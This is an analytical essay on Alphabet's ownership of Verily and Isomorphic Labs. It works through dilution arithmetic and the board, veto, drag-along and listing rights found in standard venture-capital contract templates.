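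Alphabet's control of Verily ended on 19 March 2026, when Verily announced a $300 million funding round. Series X Capital, a fund set up with X to build companies out of X's projects, led the round, and Alphabet, the hospital group UCHealth and the University of Colorado Anschutz also invested. According to Verily (2026), Alphabet remained "a significant minority investor" but no longer had a controlling stake. Verily also changed from a limited liability company into a corporation, Verily Health Inc.

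#### How $300 million could end Alphabet's control

A round of this size would not normally be enough to end a parent company's control. Suppose that Alphabet owned 60% of Verily before the round and that outsiders supplied all the new money. For Alphabet's stake to fall to 50% or below, the new shares would have to make up at least a sixth of the company, which means a post-money valuation of $1.8 billion or less. Alphabet bought some of the new shares, so the valuation would have to be even lower. Verily had raised $1 billion in a single round less than four years earlier.

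Verily's value may have fallen that far, or Alphabet may already have held not much more than half of the company. Alternatively, Alphabet may have agreed to give up shares or votes when Verily became a corporation, which required new contracts between the owners anyway. Verily has not published its valuation or Alphabet's percentage before or after the round, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from dilution. Alphabet had just put a reported $13 billion into Waymo, so it could easily have kept control of Verily by investing more.

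#### The reasons given

Porat, Alphabet's chief investment officer, said new investors would help Verily "further scale the business". That explains why Verily raised money but not why Alphabet gave up control, since Waymo has also brought in investors and grown. Verily said it became a corporation to be more attractive to investors, according to Hoodline (2026). That is plausible, because venture funds generally prefer corporations, and a company usually has to be one before it lists on an American stock exchange.

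SiliconANGLE (2026) suggests another benefit. Hospitals may hesitate to share sensitive data with a subsidiary of Google's parent, and an independent Verily can present itself as neutral. This is probably the best explanation for giving up control in particular, but it is a reporter's interpretation, and neither company cited it when announcing the deal. There is also no public sign that Temasek or any other early investor pushed Alphabet out.

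#### What Verily's investors gained

Verily can now raise money, choose partners and perhaps list its shares without needing Alphabet's majority vote, though Alphabet may still hold vetoes through its contracts. UCHealth and the University of Colorado Anschutz were already working with Verily when they invested, so they can influence its products as both customers and shareholders. The chipmaker Nvidia also bought a stake in September 2026. Pennic (2026), in *Verily Secures Strategic Investment from NVIDIA to Accelerate Precision Health AI Platform*, still describes Alphabet as a minority holder without control.

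Gillett is chairman and chief executive. Neither the March nor the September announcement names any other directors, so it is unclear whether Series X, Alphabet or Temasek has a seat.

It is also unclear whether Temasek still owns shares in Verily. In September, Verily (2026) listed its current investors as Alphabet, Series X, UCHealth "and others", which may include Temasek. If Temasek has kept its shares since 2017, it has waited nearly ten years without a stock market listing, and Alphabet giving up control does not by itself provide Temasek with any cash.

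#### A warning about Alphabet's accounts

Verily's case also weakens the inference that Alphabet still consolidated Isomorphic in June. That inference rests on Isomorphic's absence from the acquisitions and divestitures section of the June report. The same section of the March report covers two purchases and the planned GFiber deal but omits Verily, although Alphabet had given up control of Verily twelve days before the quarter ended.

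The March report contains at most an indirect trace of Verily's removal from Alphabet's accounts. Goodwill in the Other Bets segment, the part of past purchase prices that Alphabet could not assign to specific assets, fell from $850 million to $291 million. Removing Verily could have caused this, but so could reclassifying GFiber. Isomorphic is probably worth much more than Verily, and a parent that loses control of a valuable subsidiary usually has to record a gain or loss on the stake it keeps, so Alphabet would have had more to report if it had lost control of Isomorphic. The lack of any mention of Isomorphic is therefore some evidence that Alphabet kept control, though weaker than it would be if the report had mentioned Verily.

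### Where Isomorphic fits

Isomorphic's list of investors looks much more like Waymo's. Sequoia co-led Waymo's February round and Isomorphic's Series C, and the same partner, Konstantine Buhler, spoke for the firm both times. Andreessen Horowitz, Temasek, GV and CapitalG also own shares in both companies. These firms bought into Isomorphic with experience of owning a small part of another company that Alphabet controls. MGX is not among Waymo's named investors, but its co-founder Mubadala has been one since 2020.

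Isomorphic, like Waymo, needs a lot of capital. It has raised $7.7 billion in under twenty months, compared with $5.7 billion in Waymo's first sixteen months of selling shares to outsiders. Alphabet has a reason to share such costs. Its Other Bets segment, which includes both companies, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

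However, Waymo was already carrying paying passengers when it first took outside money, and by February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Isomorphic has income from drug companies but no product of its own, so it would probably find borrowing harder, though not necessarily impossible. According to Octus, Waymo's intellectual property and the large sums its shareholders had invested attracted lenders despite its losses, and Isomorphic has both. If it can't borrow, it will have to sell more shares, and Alphabet will have to keep buying or its ownership percentage will fall.

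Verily most resembles Isomorphic in its type of business, since both work in health and need the trust of customers with valuable secrets. But Isomorphic has less to gain from looking neutral. Its four drug-company partners all signed while it described itself as an Alphabet company, so Alphabet's ownership has not put off the customers it most needs.

Isomorphic differs from Verily most in its reliance on Google's technology. Verily had left Google's systems more than a year before Alphabet gave up control, whereas Isomorphic still builds on research it shares with Google DeepMind and uses Google's computing. A similar move away from Google's systems would be a sign that Alphabet was preparing to give up control of Isomorphic, but there is no evidence of one so far. Alphabet could also give up control without such a move. Anthropic buys computing from Google without belonging to Alphabet,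 and Isomorphic could do the same under a long contract. Access to DeepMind's future research would be harder to replace.

Isomorphic is also closer to Alphabet's main business than Verily was. AI research now supports most of what Google sells, and Isomorphic's engine grew out of that research. Hassabis, who runs Isomorphic, has also been Alphabet's chief scientist since August 2026, when he stopped running DeepMind day to day, Axios reported. Waymo also depends on AI, but it sells taxi rides, and neither of its two chief executives has a comparable job at Alphabet. Alphabet would therefore lose more than a share of the profits if it gave up Isomorphic.

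Waymo and Verily are too few cases to show that Alphabet keeps its successful companies and lets go of the struggling ones, or that it would therefore keep Isomorphic, with its reported $50 billion valuation. The two also differ in size, industry, customers and need for cash, any of which might explain why Alphabet treated them differently. Success could even lead Alphabet to let Isomorphic go, since investors would pay the most for its shares in a listing if its first drugs did well.

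Hassabis's remark in May that a full separation was an option also doesn't settle whether Alphabet will keep control of Isomorphic. Krafcik said much the same about Waymo in 2020, and Alphabet still has its majority there. Alphabet lost control of Verily nine years after Temasek invested, and Isomorphic took its first outside money only in March 2025.

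## Who can decide what: stakes, votes and vetoes compared

Waymo and Verily show that Alphabet can keep its majority by buying new shares, or give it up. Alphabet's current stake in Isomorphic is not public, but arithmetic gives a plausible range. Standard venture contracts also show what the other investors could do with their shares.

### How far three rounds could have diluted Alphabet

Suppose Alphabet owned all of Isomorphic before March 2025, other investors supplied all the money in the three rounds, and the third round's valuation includes the new cash. The valuations below for the first two rounds are invented. The third is the Bloomberg figure that Dina relayed.

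| Round | Money raised | Post-money valuation | Share of company sold | Alphabet's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $600 million | $3 billion (invented) | 20% | 80% |
| Series B | $2.1 billion | $10 billion (invented) | 21% | 63.2% |
| Series C | $5 billion | $50 billion (reported) | 10% | 56.9% |

Alphabet keeps 80% of the company after the first round, 79% of that stake after the second and 90% of what remains after the third, which leaves it with about 57% (0.80 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.569).

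If the other assumptions hold, Alphabet would have lost its majority only if the Series B valued the company below about $6.9 billion and so sold more than 30.6% of it. In that case, Isomorphic's value would have risen more than sevenfold between May and November, which is possible but would be extraordinary. The result is just as sensitive to the Series A valuation. At $2 billion instead of $3 billion, that round would have sold 30% of the company, and Alphabet would now own 49.8%.

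Employee shares would lower Alphabet's percentage too. If staff held 10% of the company after the Series C, Alphabet's stake would fall from 57% to 51%. It would lose its majority if staff held more than about 12%.

The example's least realistic assumption is that Alphabet bought nothing. Alphabet's accounts suggest that outsiders paid at most $400 million in the Series A and had paid at most $558 million towards the Series B by the end of June 2026. At the same valuations, outsiders would have owned 13.3% after the Series A and 16.1% after the Series B. If they then bought the entire Series C, they would own 24.5%, leaving Alphabet and its two funds with about 75%. If outsiders also paid for the rest of the Series B after June, that share would be about 62%. Any shares Alphabet bought in November would raise it.

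### Who appoints the board

Isomorphic's contracts are private, so the best substitute is a standard set of contracts. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* page calls the American set "industry-embraced", but only a starting point. Isomorphic's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, is American, which is a slight reason to prefer that set. However, one of the firm's lawyers helped write the British set, according to UK Private Capital.

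NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* lets preferred shareholders elect an agreed number of directors and ordinary shareholders elect others. All shareholders vote together on the remaining seats. Alphabet presumably holds most of Isomorphic's ordinary shares and most of the total votes, so it would choose every director except those the preferred shareholders elect.

An investor can secure a board seat by contract. Under NVCA's template *Voting Agreement* (2025), all shareholders promise to vote for a director chosen by a named investor, as long as that investor and its affiliates keep a minimum holding. They also promise not to remove that director unless the investor asks, except perhaps for misconduct. If Thrive has such a clause, Alphabet can't use its majority to remove Thrive's director. The template also reserves a seat for the chief executive, who at Isomorphic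 is currently Hassabis.

BVCA's *Articles of Association* (2023), the British template, suggests that an investor should hold at least 10% of the company to get a board seat, though the parties can change this. In the example, Thrive's 2025 shares would now make up at most 9.5% of Isomorphic, so whether it qualified could depend on how many shares it bought in 2026. MGX, Temasek and the British fund would probably hold far less than 10%.

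A board seat also protects an investor less than it appears to, because a director must act for the whole company, while an investor can generally vote its shares for its own benefit. The British template can require an investor's director to be present before a board meeting starts, but if that director stays away, the others can adjourn the meeting and then hold it without them.

### Which vetoes need a class vote

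The standard vetoes belong to the preferred shareholders as a group, and the American template counts all series of preferred shares together. An investor can therefore block a decision alone only if the other preferred shareholders hold too few shares to reach the agreed threshold.

In the example, preferred shares would make up about 43% of Isomorphic after the Series C. The British fund's £10 million investment would give it about 0.3% of that class. If MGX had supplied half of the $558 million, its Series B shares would be about 6% of the class, and it could block a decision alone only if the approval threshold were above 94%. Thrive's 2025 shares could be as much as 22% of the class, enough to block a decision alone at any threshold above 78%.

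Alphabet may hold more of the preferred shares than any other investor. If it and its funds bought the same preferred shares as everyone else, the payments in its accounts imply that they held about 43% of the class, not counting any Series C shares they bought. Another $1.5 billion or so in November would have given them more than half. This could easily have happened, since Isomorphic Labs described Alphabet's investment in that round as "significant". If consent from the preferred shareholders requires only a simple majority, Alphabet could then give it alone. The American template excludes shares held by investors under sanctions from the count, but not those held by a parent company, so Thrive's lawyers would have needed to add that protection.

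Separate votes for each series would give some investors more power. Thrive may have bought up to two-thirds of the Series A, which would give it a veto in that series' vote. Greenoaks and Sequoia presumably bought a large part of the Series C. The state investors would gain much less, because Alphabet and its funds appear to have bought nearly three-quarters of the Series B.

A lead investor can also ask for its own veto. According to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, some leads try to require their own consent even when they hold less than half of the preferred shares. Thrive, Greenoaks and Sequoia were in the best position to ask for this. An investor that joins on a lead's terms would normally find it harder.

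A veto's effect depends on its wording as well as its threshold. The notes to the NVCA's template certificate describe a case in which a Delaware court found that vetoes did not cover a merger that put a new holding company above the old one and turned preferred shares into ordinary ones. The template now explicitly lists mergers and similar reorganisations. In another case, a company issued debt without the required consent, and the court left the debt in place and the investor to seek damages. The template therefore offers wording that makes such acts void.

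These vetoes mostly restrict the company, so they may not stop Alphabet from selling its own shares. However, under the NVCA voting agreement, anyone selling more than half of the votes to a single buyer must let all preferred shareholders join the sale. The sellers must also divide the money as if the buyer had acquired the whole company, so that preferred shareholders get their liquidation preference. Under these terms, Thrive or MGX could sell alongside Alphabet but could not block the sale.

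### Information and the right to keep investing

Each qualifying investor can use some rights without a class vote. Under NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), an investor with enough shares receives annual and quarterly accounts, the approved budget and a quarterly count of the company's shares. It can also visit the company and question its managers, who may withhold trade secrets. Smaller investors give up their legal right to inspect the company's records and can ask only for the share count. The British fund would probably have only these limited rights unless it negotiated better terms.

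Under the template, the company may refuse inspection visits from competitors, which could affect Thrive because of its stake in Chai Discovery. But a financial investor does not count as a competitor if it owns less than 20% of every rival and has no right to appoint a director at any of them. It is not public whether Thrive meets both conditions at Chai. According to the template's notes, large venture funds usually expect an exemption anyway.

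An optional clause for foreign investors in an American company withholds unpublished technical information but lets them see financial results. Lawyers often use side letters to remove a foreign investor's right to a board observer, so that the investment doesn't trigger an American security review. If MGX or Temasek has a side letter with Isomorphic, the letter may therefore limit the investor's rights instead of adding to them.

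Larger investors can also buy a part of each new issue equal to their percentage of the company. In the example, Alphabet would have had to buy about $3.2 billion of the Series C shares to keep the 63.2% it held before the round. Investors often waive this right and negotiate how to divide the new shares, but having it strengthens their position.

### Who can force a sale or a listing

A "drag-along" clause obliges every shareholder to join a sale once certain groups have approved it. In the American template, approval must come from an agreed percentage of the preferred shareholders, the holders of most of the ordinary shares owned by people who work at the company, and sometimes the board. According to the template's notes, the aim is normally to stop a few small shareholders from delaying a sale, not to let investors force one alone. At Isomorphic, Alphabet would surely have insisted that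 any such sale require its consent.

The British version of the drag-along right looks more dangerous for small investors. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, says it lets a majority of shareholders force everyone else to sell. With 57% or more, Alphabet could be that majority alone, unless the contracts set a higher threshold or also require the investors' consent. It could then force MGX or Temasek to sell at a time they would not have chosen.

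The American clause has safeguards. Every holder of the same series must get the same price per share, and a shareholder's liability to the buyer normally can't exceed what it receives. No shareholder has to change its business contracts with the company or the buyer, which would prevent a buyer from using the clause to make Alphabet extend a DeepMind licence or keep supplying cheap computing.

Investors can also press for a stock market listing. Under the NVCA agreement, holders of a majority of the shares converted from preferred stock can require the company to register those shares for public sale in the United States. This right typically starts three to five years after signing, so if Isomorphic and its investors adopted new terms in November 2026, the earliest date would fall between late 2029 and late 2031. Optional wording in the agreement bars foreign investors from making this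 demand.

### The investors side by side

In this table, D marks facts documented by companies, governments or official records, R marks press reports and I marks inferences. The stakes are based on the example's valuations.

| Investor | Likely stake | Source of money | Known or usual rights | Interest in a sale or listing | Other levers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Probably a majority, 57% to 75% with its funds, or more if it bought heavily in November (I) | Its own cash (D) | The only registered controller in late 2025 (D); probably chooses most directors (I) | Doesn't need the cash (D); a listing would put a market price on its stake (I) | Google's computing, DeepMind's research, and Hassabis's post at Alphabet (D) |
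| GV and CapitalG | Unknown, included in Alphabet's figure (I) | Alphabet (D) | Preferred shares, probably voted with Alphabet's (I) | Their partners may share in the profit (I) | Medical expertise at GV (I) |
| Thrive Capital | Up to 9.5% from 2025, plus its 2026 purchases (I) | Probably its funds' limited partners (I) | Perhaps a board seat or a veto of its own (I) | Has to return money to its investors eventually (I) | Led two rounds (D) |
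| MGX | Under 5% from the Series B (I) | Abu Dhabi, possibly with outside clients (I) | Accounts, a share of class votes, perhaps a side letter (I) | Greater if it used its new fund (I) | Money for later rounds (I) |
| Temasek | Under 5% from the Series B (I) | Its own assets, owned by Singapore (D) | Accounts and a share of class votes (I) | No fund deadline (D) | Money for later rounds, contacts in Singapore (I) |
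| UK Sovereign AI Fund | About 0.1% (I) | British taxpayers (D) | No special conditions found (R) | Wants companies to stay in Britain (D) | The government's regulators and its power to screen deals (D) |
| Greenoaks and Sequoia | Under 10% together (I) | Probably their funds' limited partners (I) | Perhaps board seats or vetoes in the newest series (I) | Have to return money to their investors eventually (I) | Led the latest round (D) |

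The table omits Andreessen Horowitz and the unnamed Series C investors because too little is known about their positions. Far more is documented about the investors than about their rights, and no entry in the "likely stake" column is marked D.

### Do the state investors gain control?

The best case for this claim rests on sources of influence other than share percentages. MGX and Temasek can offer money for later rounds, and Isomorphic may need a lot of it before a drug earns anything. The British government regulates trials and can block or unwind deals on security grounds. A small shareholder can also decide a close class vote, and the three states could act together. A private side letter could give any of the three a right that outsiders would never see.

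Even so, the state investors would struggle to gain control. Based on the amounts in Alphabet's accounts, the Series B would give all four of its outside investors, including Thrive, a combined stake of about 5% of Isomorphic and 12% of its preferred shares. Even if the four had paid for the whole round, they would hold only 19% of the company and 44% of the preferred shares. The state investors' November purchases would add to their stake, but that round sold only about 10% of the company, and they shared it with Alphabet, Thrive and the new investors.

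The three states also want different things. Britain wants the company to stay in London, while Singapore would gain more from work moving to Asia, and Abu Dhabi from work moving to the Gulf. They might all oppose a sale at a low price, but so would any other investor.

A state investor could plausibly influence a decision such as where Isomorphic opens an office. It would need far more generous contract terms than normal to choose the chief executive or direct the research. Britain's power to stop a takeover is separate from its shareholding.

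### Do Alphabet's several stakes lock in its control?

The ownership figures support this claim more strongly. In the main example, Alphabet keeps a majority even if it bought no shares in the round, and about three-quarters if its accounts are a good guide. It can afford to buy more in every round. The American template combines affiliates' shares when deciding whether an investor has enough for a board seat or information rights, so GV's and CapitalG's shares could count with Alphabet's. If the three also hold most of the preferred shares, they might control the vetoes meant for outside investors.

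A majority doesn't guarantee that Alphabet can do whatever it likes. The investors may have excluded Alphabet's preferred shares from class votes, or made Thrive's consent compulsory. Isomorphic could also have classes of ordinary shares with different voting rights. And if the British company itself sold the shares, changing its articles would require 75% of the votes cast. Alphabet could only just reach that alone in the more favourable calculation, and at 57% it would need support from other shareholders.

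Splitting the money between three channels probably adds little to Alphabet's control, because a single Alphabet stake of the same size would carry the same votes. GV's separate partners might make the group slightly less united. Alphabet very probably controls Isomorphic because of its total stake, its technology and its relationship with Hassabis. That control is not locked in, because Alphabet can choose to give it up, as it did at Verily.

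### Does outside money prepare a separation?

The best evidence for this claim, besides Hassabis's remark that a full split is an option, is that Isomorphic is gaining what an independent company would need. It already has outside shareholders, investor contracts and a negotiated price, and it plans to use the Series C money to build its own infrastructure for clinical development. Thrive, Greenoaks and Sequoia will eventually want to sell their shares, and the standard contracts give investors ways to press for a listing.

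But Isomorphic would need most of this even if it stayed inside Alphabet. A subsidiary with outside shareholders also needs contracts and a credible share price, and any company testing drugs on people needs clinical staff. Alphabet invested in all three rounds, which suggests it isn't preparing to leave, although a parent might also invest to raise the value of a stake it planned to sell. Alphabet could keep control even after a listing by selling a small part of the company to the public and keeping most of the votes.

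Staying with Alphabet also has practical advantages. In November, Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines", while turmoil at Nvidia was worrying some other AI companies, according to Dina. Google probably provides that security, and an independent Isomorphic would have to negotiate for it.

Outside money makes a split easier, but it isn't good evidence that Alphabet has decided on one. The minority investors probably couldn't force a split, but they could make one harder if it required a new constitution or a new class of shares and they controlled the class vote. Alphabet might avoid that vote by giving its Isomorphic shares directly to its own shareholders, if the contracts allow it.
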